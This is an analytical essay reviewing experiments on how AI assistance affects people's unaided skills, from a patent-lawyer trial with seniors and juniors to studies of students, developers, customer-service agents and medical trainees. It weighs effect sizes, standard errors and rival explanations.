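Suppose two junior associates at a law firm use an AI tool to write drafts that would each score 25 in the ladder example. Without the tool, one would have scored 14 and the other 24. The senior partner can't tell from the drafts which associate is more skilled. She might find out when a client asks why a claim mentions the hinge, or when the tool makes a mistake and only one associate notices. Nordqvist suggests that employers ask whether an employee can explain why an edit is right, which a finished document doesn't show.

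Before AI, a good draft was reasonable evidence that its author could write well. Noy and Zhang's correlations suggest that AI weakens this evidence, since people's unaided performance on one task predicted their performance on the next only about half as well when they used AI for the second task. An employer who promotes people based on assisted work will more often promote the wrong person, at least if the job also requires judgment that the tool can't supply.

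Assisted scores are also weak evidence of whether people are learning, and *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) criticizes earlier research for neglecting such effects on workers. In the patent trial, a junior lawyer could have learned a lot about dependent claims between day 10 and day 90, or forgotten some of what he knew, and InFlow might have brought his draft up to much the same standard either way.

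## Without the tool: what senior lawyers gained and juniors did not

The redlining test at the end of the trial, which everyone took without AI, is the only evidence of what the lawyers had learned. Park reports that seniors who had used InFlow for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used it scored no higher on average than other juniors, but their scores were more spread out in both directions. Nordqvist describes the same pattern.

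### The size of the seniors' gain

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 SD means that a randomly chosen senior from the treatment group would outscore one from the control group about 62 percent of the time. If the graders disagreed about redlining as much as they did about the trial's tests in general, the gain in true quality would be 0.52 to 0.56 SD.

Senior lawyers' unaided reviewing improved by 0.45 SD, which is a lot for three months. It also seems to be more than their drafting improved while they were using the tool. AI improved the second set of drafts by 0.38 SD on average, and juniors improved more than seniors, so the seniors' gain must have been less than 0.38 SD. The reviewing and drafting figures are not strictly comparable, because each depends on how widely the control group's scores varied on that test. Still, it would be surprising if three months of using a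 writing tool improved a lawyer's unaided reviewing more than the tool itself improved her writing.

Chance may have inflated the estimated effect on the seniors' reviewing. Estimates from small trials vary a lot, and people pay the most attention to the large ones. If the true effect were 0.25 SD, a trial of this size would still produce an estimate of 0.45 SD or more about one time in five.

### How a mental model could help someone learn

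Autor told Lichtenberg that only people with "foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills. Someone with such a model could learn by comparing the AI's text with it.

Suppose InFlow drafts some claims for a hose nozzle with a collar that controls the flow of water. One claim covers a valve that opens "when the collar rotates clockwise". A senior lawyer already has a rough idea of how she would write the claim, and her version wouldn't mention a direction. Comparing the two versions, she realizes that a competitor could avoid InFlow's claim by making the collar turn the other way. InFlow also proposes a dependent claim for a collar that clicks into a half-open position. She hadn't thought of that, but she can see why competitors would want to copy it, so she keeps the claim and is more likely to think of something similar next time.

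A junior lawyer reads the same two claims with no version of his own to compare them with, and both seem well written. He can accept or reject each one, but he won't soon find out whether he was right, because a patent examiner usually takes more than a year to respond to an application and the trial lasted three months. The senior lawyer didn't need to wait for the examiner because she could judge the claims herself.

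Juniors also get feedback from seniors' redlining, but AI may make that less useful. If InFlow wrote most of a draft, the corrections mostly concern InFlow's mistakes, and the junior doesn't learn what he would have got wrong on his own. Cline argues that AI disrupts "constructive drafting", one of the ways lawyers build expertise. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a theoretical paper about how companies use AI, likewise assumes that people acquire hard-to-document skills through unassisted practice, which AI tools displace. In the trial, the juniors may have learned some things from InFlow's text and missed others by writing less themselves. These effects could roughly cancel out, so little net change wouldn't mean that the tool had no effect.

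*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often divided up the task, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted, delegated to the AI and checked the result superficially. It also found that people tended to get less of the task done when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding. A junior with a deadline therefore has good reason to work in ways that teach him less. But the sample is small, and how experts use AI doesn't show how much they learn from it.

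Autor's "only" is too strong as a general rule, because in other studies some experts got worse and some novices improved. Scientific American describes Polish endoscopists, each of whom had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, who began using AI and then found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomized trial in which law students who used AI early in a task did better later without it. A mental model may help people learn from AI, but these cases suggest that it is neither necessary nor enough.

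### Whether the test favored seniors

Seniors' familiarity with work like redlining can't by itself explain the result. Seniors in the control group also review drafts for a living, so comparing the two groups of seniors cancels out that advantage.

The test may still have detected seniors' learning better than juniors'. Suppose the flawed draft contains ten serious errors. A senior who would have caught eight now catches nine, and the graders raise her mark from 4 to 5. A junior who would have caught two now catches three, but his draft is still full of problems and gets a 2 either way. Including some easier errors, or counting how many errors each lawyer found, would reduce this problem.

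Seniors may also have learned more because they spent more of the three months reviewing what InFlow wrote. An experiment could separate this explanation from Autor's by randomly assigning some juniors to write a critique of each passage before accepting it. If those juniors improved as much as the seniors, their lack of a mature mental model would not have been the main obstacle to learning.

Another possibility is that the seniors learned to spot the typical faults of AI-written patent text, such as overstating what an invention does. An AI model wrote the flawed draft that the lawyers corrected, and the treatment group had spent three months reading such text. The control group had probably read less of it. Patent lawyers will increasingly need this skill, but it is narrower than the "stronger judgment" that Autor and Rodchenko described in their Google Research post. The researchers could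 have tested this explanation by also giving the lawyers a flawed draft written by a human.

This would not explain why the juniors failed to gain, since they had read the same kind of text. They may not have noticed its faults, in which case the explanation would again depend on mental models.

The redlining and the second drafting test shared a time limit, which could explain why seniors gained and juniors did not, even if nobody learned anything. Perhaps seniors with InFlow finished the draft early and spent the extra time on the redlining, while juniors with InFlow used theirs to keep improving the draft. This explanation is wrong if the time reports that Autor planned to collect show that seniors with and without InFlow spent equally long on the redlining.

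### How precise the results are

The simplest rival explanation is chance. The juniors' result is a comparison between just 17 people with InFlow and seven without it.

The standard error of an estimate measures how far luck typically moves it. For the difference between two group averages, when the scores in both groups have an SD of 1, it is

√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. For the juniors, this gives √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45. For the seniors, with 45 in the treatment group and 22 in the control group, it gives about 0.26. To find the standard error of the difference between the two effects, one squares both standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 0.52.

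An estimate plus or minus roughly two standard errors gives a 95 percent range. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 percent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true effect. The table treats the juniors' average gain as exactly zero.

| | With InFlow | Without InFlow | Estimated effect (SD) | Rough standard error | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
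| Seniors | 45 | 22 | 0.45 | 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.96 |
| Juniors | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| Seniors' effect minus juniors' effect | | | 0.45 | 0.52 | −0.57 to 1.47 |

These are rough estimates based on the group sizes, with no adjustments. Autor and colleagues have every lawyer's scores and can adjust for differences among firms and graders, so the standard errors in their working paper are more reliable wherever they differ from these.

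Even the seniors' gain is uncertain by this calculation, since its range just includes zero. Adjusting for differences among firms, graders and so on could easily change that. If those differences explained about 22 percent of the variation in scores, which is realistic, the standard error would fall to 0.23 and the range would exclude zero. Even without adjustment, if one starts with no opinion about the effect, the figures make it about 96 percent likely that using InFlow helped the seniors' reviewing at least a little. The time limit and the AI-written draft remain possible reasons for the improvement.

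The juniors' range is far wider, and includes both a gain as large as the seniors' and a loss nearly twice that size. Even if using InFlow had improved the juniors' reviewing by 0.45 SD, there would be about a one-in-six chance of an estimate of zero or below. If it had made their reviewing worse by 0.30 SD, there would be a one-in-four chance of an estimate of zero or above.

Most of this uncertainty comes from having only seven controls. If one of them had a bad afternoon and scored 2 SD lower than he normally would, his group's average would fall by 0.29 SD, and the juniors with InFlow would appear to have gained that much. Recruiting more juniors to use InFlow would hardly have helped, because even with thousands of them, the standard error would stay at about 0.38 with seven controls.

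### The gap between seniors and juniors

Autor's word "disequalizer" is about a difference between AI's effects on seniors and juniors. The finding that seniors improved and juniors did not doesn't establish this difference on its own. One estimate can be clearly above zero and another near zero without the two being clearly different from each other, especially if the second is very imprecise.

The skill gap among lawyers who used InFlow is the seniors' average minus the juniors' average. The gap among the lawyers who did not is the same subtraction for the control group. How much the tool widened the gap is therefore

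(seniors with − juniors with) − (seniors without − juniors without)

which one can rearrange as

(seniors with − seniors without) − (juniors with − juniors without)

The second version is the effect on seniors minus the effect on juniors, shown in the last row of the table. The best estimate is that InFlow widened the gap by 0.45 SD, but the range runs from narrowing it by 0.57 SD to widening it by 1.47 SD.

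Adjustments are unlikely to make the range exclude zero, because they would have to explain about 80 percent of the variation in scores. Yet by the earlier calculation, between 26 and 36 percent of the variation comes from the graders' disagreements. Allowing for strict and lenient graders could remove some of that, but surely not enough.

The trial's estimate of the gap had a standard error of 0.52. If AI really does widen the gap by 0.45 SD, the trial had only about a 14 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, meaning one whose 95 percent range excludes zero. To reach the usual target of an 80 percent chance, it would have needed about 620 lawyers to finish, divided equally among juniors and seniors with and without the tool. Even the registered maximum of 350 would have been too few.

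The trial was so small that the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. The data still lean toward Autor's claim. For a reader with no prior opinion about whether AI widens or narrows the skill gap, these figures make it about 80 percent likely that InFlow widened it. That makes the idea worth testing in a larger trial but is well short of what most economists would accept as a finding.

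The researchers could learn somewhat more from the existing data by using each lawyer's years in practice instead of dividing the lawyers into two groups at seven years. Mental models presumably develop gradually, so if they explain the result, a lawyer with six years in practice should benefit nearly as much as one with eight, and one with 20 should probably benefit more than either. A sudden jump at seven years would suggest that the change in a lawyer's duties matters more, or that the pattern is due to chance.

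### The split among the juniors

If the split in the juniors' scores is real, the tool helped some beginners and held others back, which may be the trial's most useful result for someone starting a career.

Both main explanations could produce a split among the juniors. The trial counted everyone with less than seven years in practice as a junior, so some probably had well-developed mental models and others had hardly any. The more advanced juniors might have learned from InFlow as the seniors did, while the others relied on it. If so, the best scores should have come from the juniors with the most experience. Alternatively, juniors with equal experience might have used the tool differently. One might have asked the chat function why a claim was weak, while another pasted in whatever the tool wrote. In that case, those who questioned the tool most should have scored best.

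How people use AI may also change as they get used to it. Catrinescu cites Anthropic data in which long-standing users of the company's AI assistant were less likely to delegate by simply giving instructions and more likely to iterate on their own work. Those users had more experience with the assistant, but not necessarily with their profession. If better habits come from practice with AI, a firm could try to teach them to juniors in their first month.

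However, the evidence for a split is even weaker than the evidence about the average, because a larger group tends to include more extreme scores. If all the juniors' scores came from the same bell-shaped distribution, the best and worst of the 17 with InFlow would be about 3.6 SD apart on average, and the best and worst of the seven without it only about 2.7. So even if the tool did nothing, the juniors with InFlow would tend to have a higher top score and a lower bottom score.

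Comparing standard deviations avoids that problem but requires many more people. With 17 juniors in one group and seven in the other, the SD among those with InFlow would have to be about 2.3 times the SD among those without it for the difference to be significant on a standard test. Suppose the tool raised half the juniors' scores by 0.6 SD and lowered the other half's by 0.6 SD, regardless of how good they were to begin with. These large effects would increase the SD by only 17 percent. For the SD to become 2.3 times as large, the tool would have to raise half the juniors' scores by about 2 SD and lower the other half's by just as much, which is hard to believe after three months of ordinary work.

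The researchers also had no redlining scores from before the trial, so they can't identify which juniors improved. A low score after three months with InFlow could come from a lawyer the tool had made careless or one who was already a poor reviewer.

### What follows for Autor's claim

The junior lawyers' average score in the trial shows no sign that AI made them worse. Some of the low scores might reflect a loss of skill, but there is no way to tell them from the low scores that any group of 17 would include. The trial is also too small to rule out an average loss, so a law firm shouldn't conclude from it that its juniors are safe.

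The juniors' average score showed no gain, but this doesn't establish that AI has no effect on junior lawyers. The result is compatible with anything from a large loss to a large gain. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, researchers would need about 400 juniors, divided equally between the two groups, to show that the effect lies within 0.2 SD of zero.

The trial therefore provides reasonable but not conclusive evidence that seniors became better at reviewing a flawed draft, but it could not establish whether juniors did.

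"Skill-disequalizer" thus fairly describes the averages, but as a claim about what AI does, it is a hypothesis. Autor's cautious opening, "Our data suggest", suits the evidence. The evidence doesn't support his claim that "only" people with mental models improved, because that would require knowing that the juniors didn't improve.

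## Experiments in which people were no better, or worse, once the AI was gone

The patent trial had too few juniors to show whether using AI leaves beginners less skilled when they work without it. In four experiments with more beginners, people worked on problems with or without an AI chatbot, and then everyone took a test without one. In one experiment, those who had used AI did about as well on the test as those who hadn't. In the other three, those who had used an unrestricted chatbot did worse.

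### Doing a job without learning it

In the spring of 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether management consultants at Boston Consulting Group could do data science with ChatGPT, an experiment they reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Of the 573 consultants who began, 487 finished, and most had little or no coding experience. The researchers randomly gave some of them GPT-4 and a 20-minute lesson in using it. The control group got a similar lesson in using Google, Stack Overflow (a programmers' forum) and other ordinary resources.

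Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning customer data with Python code, answering questions about statistical models, and modeling how predictable soccer matches are. The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 would be useful to the consultants but would get the tasks wrong on its own. The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on the coding task, 20 points higher on the statistics task and 17 points higher on the prediction task.

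Afterward, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. One was about the probability that three coin tosses all come up heads, and another was about filtering table rows in Python. The ChatGPT users did no better than the control group. The researchers therefore compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes its wearer stronger until they take it off. In an article for Fortune (2024), they wrote that the consultants were "not genuinely 'reskilled'".

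With only five questions, the test could easily miss what people had learned. Someone who already knew that the answer to the coin question is one in eight could not improve on it, and someone who had learned to merge two datasets may have had no chance to show it. The control group was also learning, from its own lesson and from up to three hours of struggling with the same problems. ChatGPT users therefore learned no measurably more than people using older methods, but they may still have learned something. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, concluded that "little to no knowledge is retained". The current version claims only "no evidence" that ChatGPT users answered better, which is about as much as five questions can support.

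### Answers and hints

The best-known experiment in which people did worse once the AI was gone took place in a Turkish high school in fall 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students did practice problems and took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted toward the students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

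The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes had only their books and notes. The others also had either "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor". Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor's prompt contained instructions to give hints rather than full solutions, along with the correct answer and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

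In the table, the scores for the chatbot groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base improved practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group, a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss runs from roughly 1 to 10 points, so GPT Base probably did some harm, but the harm could have been small.

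GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but they did about as well on the later exam as they would have after practising with a textbook. The range for the exam effect is about −0.11 to 0.08 SD, which rules out all but small gains and losses, at least on an exam taken straight after practice. The junior patent lawyers' average is less precise and doesn't rule out larger effects.

One possible reason GPT Base did harm is that it taught students wrong methods. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested this explanation by checking whether mistakes carried over from practice to the exam. On practice problems where GPT Base often used faulty logic, students with access to it did much worse, but they did not do detectably worse on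 the matching exam problems.

GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. This suggests that they were copying its answers. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that students tend to use standard AI tools "as an answer machine".

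If copying was the problem, a more accurate chatbot would not have solved it. Today's models rarely get high-school mathematics wrong, so students who copied from one would do better on practice problems and have even less reason to work out the answers themselves.

### Giving up sooner

The Turkish students had four sessions with AI, but a single short one may be enough to lower people's unaided scores. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. In two of them, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems. The AI group had a GPT-5 chatbot with the solutions already in its instructions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third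 experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college-admission test, with five before the chatbot disappeared and three after.

| Final problems | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
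| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by using the chatbot's answers. The researchers kept 97 percent of the AI group and only 74 percent of the control group, so the AI group they analyzed probably included more people who were already bad at fractions.

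In the second experiment, the researchers used a short test to decide whom to exclude, and everyone took it before the AI group got the chatbot. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.20 standard deviations. This is the more trustworthy figure and is almost the same as the loss among the Turkish students.

In both fraction experiments, about half of the gap in solved problems came from problems that people skipped, and the rest came from wrong answers, though the difference in skipping in the second experiment could have been due to chance. Participants' pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, and someone who skips a problem they could have solved hasn't lost a skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. This might affect a lawyer with a paying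 client less than an anonymous participant in an experiment.

People who had done their own practice also had an advantage on the final problems, because one of the three was identical to an earlier problem. Most of the control group would have solved it or tried to a few minutes before, while many in the AI group had probably only asked for the answer. That is a fair way to measure the effect of not practicing, but it doesn't show how well either group would have done on unfamiliar problems.

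How people used the chatbot seems to have affected their results. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Since participants chose how to use the chatbot, those who asked for hints may have been more motivated from the start. The groups had similar scores on the test before the experiment, but that test had only three easy problems, so it couldn't show much about motivation.

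### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied software developers learning a new tool, as professionals often must at work. They ran the experiment through a research program at Anthropic. The 52 developers had to learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps programs do several things at once. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio.

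The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, one of them a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and half also had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, work out what pieces of code did and answer questions about how Trio works.

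The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percent of the available points, though Shen and Tamkin describe it as a 17 percent difference. The effect is much bigger than the 17 percent loss in the Turkish school, which was only about 5 points out of 100 because it was measured against the control group's low average. The developers' gap was 0.74 standard deviations, with a rough 95 percent range of 0.2 to 1.3. The developers who used AI also weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

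Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to find out why the control group learned more. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Some of these errors were closely tied to what makes Trio difficult. For example, a developer might start a task but forget to tell the program to wait for it, then have to work out her mistake from Python's warning. Quiz scores differed most on the questions about finding bugs, as one would expect if the control group had learned from errors like these.

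Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questioned whether the experiment proves, as many readers had concluded, that AI makes people "slower and dumber". One reasonable objection is that the quiz came straight after a tutorial of 35 minutes or less. Most developers would forget much of what they learned within a few weeks and look it up when they needed it again, so the difference between the groups might disappear. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that skills ideally form over months or years and that their experiment covered about an hour.

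This objection limits what the experiment can show about careers, but it doesn't make the result meaningless, because finding a bug takes more than recalling a fact. A delay could also widen the gap, if developers remember a lesson better after working it out for themselves. A second quiz a month later would have helped to settle this. The developers were also told to finish as fast as they could and received a flat fee of $150, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone whose job required it, although many junior developers have deadlines too.

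The early pilot studies also showed that it is hard to stop remote participants from using AI. On the first recruitment platform, 35 percent of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25 percent still did after clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use other AI tools, and the patent lawyers apparently took their redlining test unsupervised. If people in both groups secretly used AI on the final tests, the measured differences in unaided skill would probably be too small. If people who had got used to AI cheated more, the tests would also overstate their unaided skill.

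### The practice that AI replaces

The most likely explanation for these results as a group is that AI did some of the thinking that would have taught people the skill. One of the fraction problems was ¾ ÷ ½. To solve it alone, a person has to remember that dividing by a fraction means flipping that fraction and multiplying. If she flips the wrong fraction, she gets ⅔ instead of 1½. In the experiments, she would then see the correct solution and could work out where she went wrong. When a similar problem comes up later, she has already practiced recalling the rule and knows a mistake to avoid. Someone who types "answer?" to the AI gets the right number without having to recall the rule or work through a mistake.

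Cognitive scientists found long before chatbots that people remember more when they actively work with material than when they passively take it in. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that the Turkish result is consistent with this. It also analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, and concludes that AI reduced both the time people spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. These data cover a much longer period than the experiments do, but nobody assigned AI use at random, so other changes during those years are harder to rule out as causes.

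The four experiments fit the explanation fairly well. People did worse afterward if their chatbot would give them a complete answer, as GPT Base and the chatbots for the fraction problems and Trio did. They did not do detectably worse if the chatbot would not give one, as with GPT Tutor, or could not produce a correct one by itself, as with the consultants' tasks. In those cases, people had to keep doing some of the thinking themselves. But the experiments differed in their subject matter, participants and tests, so this pattern could have other causes.

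Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, likewise calls it a hypothesis that learning depends on what people do with AI's advice, because the studies he compares didn't randomly assign people to different ways of using it. The Turkish experiment comes closest, since it randomly assigned some students to GPT Base, which gave answers, and others to GPT Tutor, which gave hints. But GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, so the two differed in accuracy as well. The researchers found that errors of logic did not carry over to the exam, which makes accuracy a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

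Lost practice could produce a pattern like the one Autor described. A senior patent lawyer who lets AI write a routine paragraph loses little, because she has written hundreds of them, while a junior misses practice he still needs. But this explains only why juniors might benefit less than seniors, not why the seniors' unaided reviewing improved. They must have learned something from working with the tool. AI also doesn't always replace practice, since people can use it to practice more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise concludes from the trials that whether delegating work to AI harms learning seems to depend on who does the thinking, "rather than on the technology as such".

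### Skills never gained and skills lost

The researchers compared the GPT Base group with the control group, not with the students' own earlier scores, so "17 percent worse" doesn't mean that the students forgot 17 percent of their mathematics. They may well have learned something, only less than the control group did.

The developers couldn't have lost any skill with Trio, because they had none to begin with. To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to measure it before and after the person uses AI, with tests of equal difficulty. They also need a comparison group, because people can get worse at something for other reasons.

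Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment may not meet these requirements, because most of its final problems were harder than the initial ones. The initial problems each required one calculation, while two of the three final problems required two or three. People who mainly asked the chatbot for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the initial test. The control group's average hardly changed, probably because it had practiced the harder kind. Those who asked for answers may have been just as good at easy fractions as they were 15 minutes earlier, but either unpracticed at hard ones or less willing to try them.

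After the Polish endoscopists began using AI, they found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before. This is a more plausible case of lost skill, because the comparison is with their own earlier work. But the study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed at the same time.

"Deskilling" is the usual word for this kind of loss, and some medical educators use "never-skilling" for the failure to develop a skill at all. The two need different remedies. An endoscopist who has become worse at spotting the growths might recover with regular sessions without AI, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but a trainee who never learned to spot them needs to be taught.

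Losing skill and failing to gain it also have opposite effects on the gap between experts and novices. The gap narrows if AI makes experts lose skill, but widens if AI stops novices from gaining it, even when experts learn nothing from using AI. AI could do both, and the gap might then hardly change, although everyone would be less skilled than they would have been without it.

### Comparing novices with experts

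To test Autor's claim directly, researchers would have to recruit both novices and experts, give AI to some of each, and later test everyone without it. None of the four experiments did this properly.

The experts in the consultants' experiment, 44 data scientists, only provided a benchmark and never used AI. Among the consultants, those with the least coding experience gained the most from ChatGPT on the coding and statistics tasks. This supports the idea that AI is a performance equalizer, but the scores measured what the consultants could do while using ChatGPT.

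The fraction experiments had no experts, though some participants were better at fractions than others. Among people who solved all three problems in the second experiment's initial test, the AI group later solved 78 percent of the final problems and the control group 85 percent. This 7-point gap is about the same as the 6-point gap among all participants, so being able to do easy fractions beforehand didn't seem to protect people from doing worse once the AI was gone.

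Shen and Tamkin compared developers by experience, and the AI group had lower average quiz scores at every level. Of the 52 developers, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, the patent trial's cutoff for seniors. If general experience were enough for people to learn from AI, these veterans should have gained from it, or at least not done worse. But they were all new to Trio, so they may have lacked the specific mental models that Autor had in mind. The groups are also too small to show whether AI affected veterans and less experienced developers differently. By the same rough calculation as for the lawyers, the standard error of that difference is about 0.56 SD, slightly larger than the patent trial's 0.52.

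The Turkish experiment has the best evidence on gaps in skill because it was much larger. Bastani and colleagues measured inequality in the students' scores with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration. Both chatbots made practice scores more equal, but neither had a significant effect on inequality in exam scores.

The index measures inequality relative to the average, so it falls even if every student gains the same number of points. Higher averages may therefore account for part of the equalizing during practice. The exam result is harder to dismiss and is some evidence against the idea that AI automatically widens gaps in skill. But these students were all still learning the material, and Autor's claim is about something more like the gap between a class and its teacher than the gap between its best and worst students.

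## Experiments in which working with AI taught people something

In other studies, people who had worked with AI, mostly beginners, later did better without it than people who had not. But some of these studies measured something slightly different from unaided skill, and the best known was not designed to measure unaided skill.

### Software outages as a test of skill

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who helped a software company's customers by text chat. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and novices gained the most.

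Those figures describe assisted work. Sometimes the assistant stopped working, and agents who were used to it had to answer customers alone. During these outages, they still handled chats faster than they had before they got the AI, according to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, by the marketing professor Yao (2026).

Suppose an agent needed 40 minutes per chat before she had the assistant and needs 34 with it. If she goes back to 40 during an outage, she has learned nothing that makes her faster. If she takes 37, she seems to have kept half of the improvement. But agents also get faster with experience. If colleagues who never had the assistant went from 40 minutes to 38 over the same months, only one of the three minutes she still saves during the outage is due to AI.

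Agents working through an outage don't know they are being tested, which is an advantage over the patent lawyers' redlining test. But handling time measures speed, and a faster answer isn't always a better one. Agents may have saved some of the assistant's best replies and pasted them in during outages. Outages might also come at unusually busy times, when customers' questions are different. They are too short to show whether an agent would still be faster after a month without the tool. They also provide much less data than ordinary days, which makes it harder to tell whether the novices, who gained the most with the assistant, also kept the largest gains without it.

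The company's assistant was trained partly on chats by the company's best agents, so its suggestions gave novices a steady supply of examples of how good agents work. Two later sets of experiments suggest that people can learn a lot from examples.

### Learning from examples

For *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues recruited 2,238 people online to practice writing cover letters. Everyone first had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. The researchers then randomly assigned people to rewrite a letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, rewrite it alone, or skip the practice. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a different letter without AI.

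People who had practiced with AI scored 0.38 SD higher on the final letter than people who had practiced alone, although they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. The next day, 87 percent of the participants came back for another unaided test, and those who had practiced with AI scored 0.41 SD higher.

To find out why, Lira and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,003 people, in which one group did not practice but looked at a letter that AI had rewritten. Compared with people who had practiced alone, this group later scored 0.37 SD higher, and people who had used the tool scored 0.34 SD higher. Both groups kept about the same lead a day later. People seem to have learned as much from seeing the rewritten letter as from using the tool.

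These results have two limitations. First, practicing alone was a weak comparison, because it took only about four minutes and, a day later, people who had done it wrote no better than those who hadn't practiced. Second, an AI model, GPT-4o, scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people could score well by learning to write like the tool, whether or not employers like that style. Human judges who compared pairs of letters also preferred those by people who had practiced with AI, but by a smaller margin. They chose these letters 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for letters by people who had practiced alone and 47 percent for letters by people who hadn't practiced.

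The second set of experiments had a firmer standard of success, because a lung scan either shows a cancer or doesn't. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who were new to diagnosing lung cancer. After a one-hour lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Some trainees, chosen at random, also saw an AI system's outline of the suspicious spot in each case, its estimate of the probability of cancer and a list of relevant features. Among trainees who then diagnosed 30 new scans without AI, those from the AI workshop were right 71.0 percent of the time and the others 67.8 percent.

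In a second experiment, 80 trainees had no AI in the workshop but used it for the first 15 of 30 scans. On the last 15, without AI, they were right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who had never had it. The reported standard errors imply a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations. That is a lot to learn from 15 scans, and another hospital should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure.

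The AI system gave these trainees a complete answer, much as the chatbots did for the people working on fractions. But the trainees could still see the scan and had to make the diagnosis themselves. They rejected 76 percent of the system's wrong diagnoses and only 14 percent of its right ones, so they weren't simply copying. The researchers had also warned them that the system made mistakes and offered the top 3 percent of performers a prize worth about $29. He and colleagues suggest that learning depends more on whether people can see the problem and the answer together, and have a reason to connect them, than on whether the AI withholds the answer.

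### Reading and writing about unfamiliar material

Professionals often start work on subjects they don't know. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in Vermont, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. The researchers allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, and about two thirds of that group did. All the students took a short test without AI straight afterward. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

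On the first test, the control group answered 56 percent of the questions correctly, and students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. Cheating may explain up to a third of that lead, because the students with AI access broke the test's rules more often. A week later, the lead was 5.1 points, or 0.27 standard deviations.

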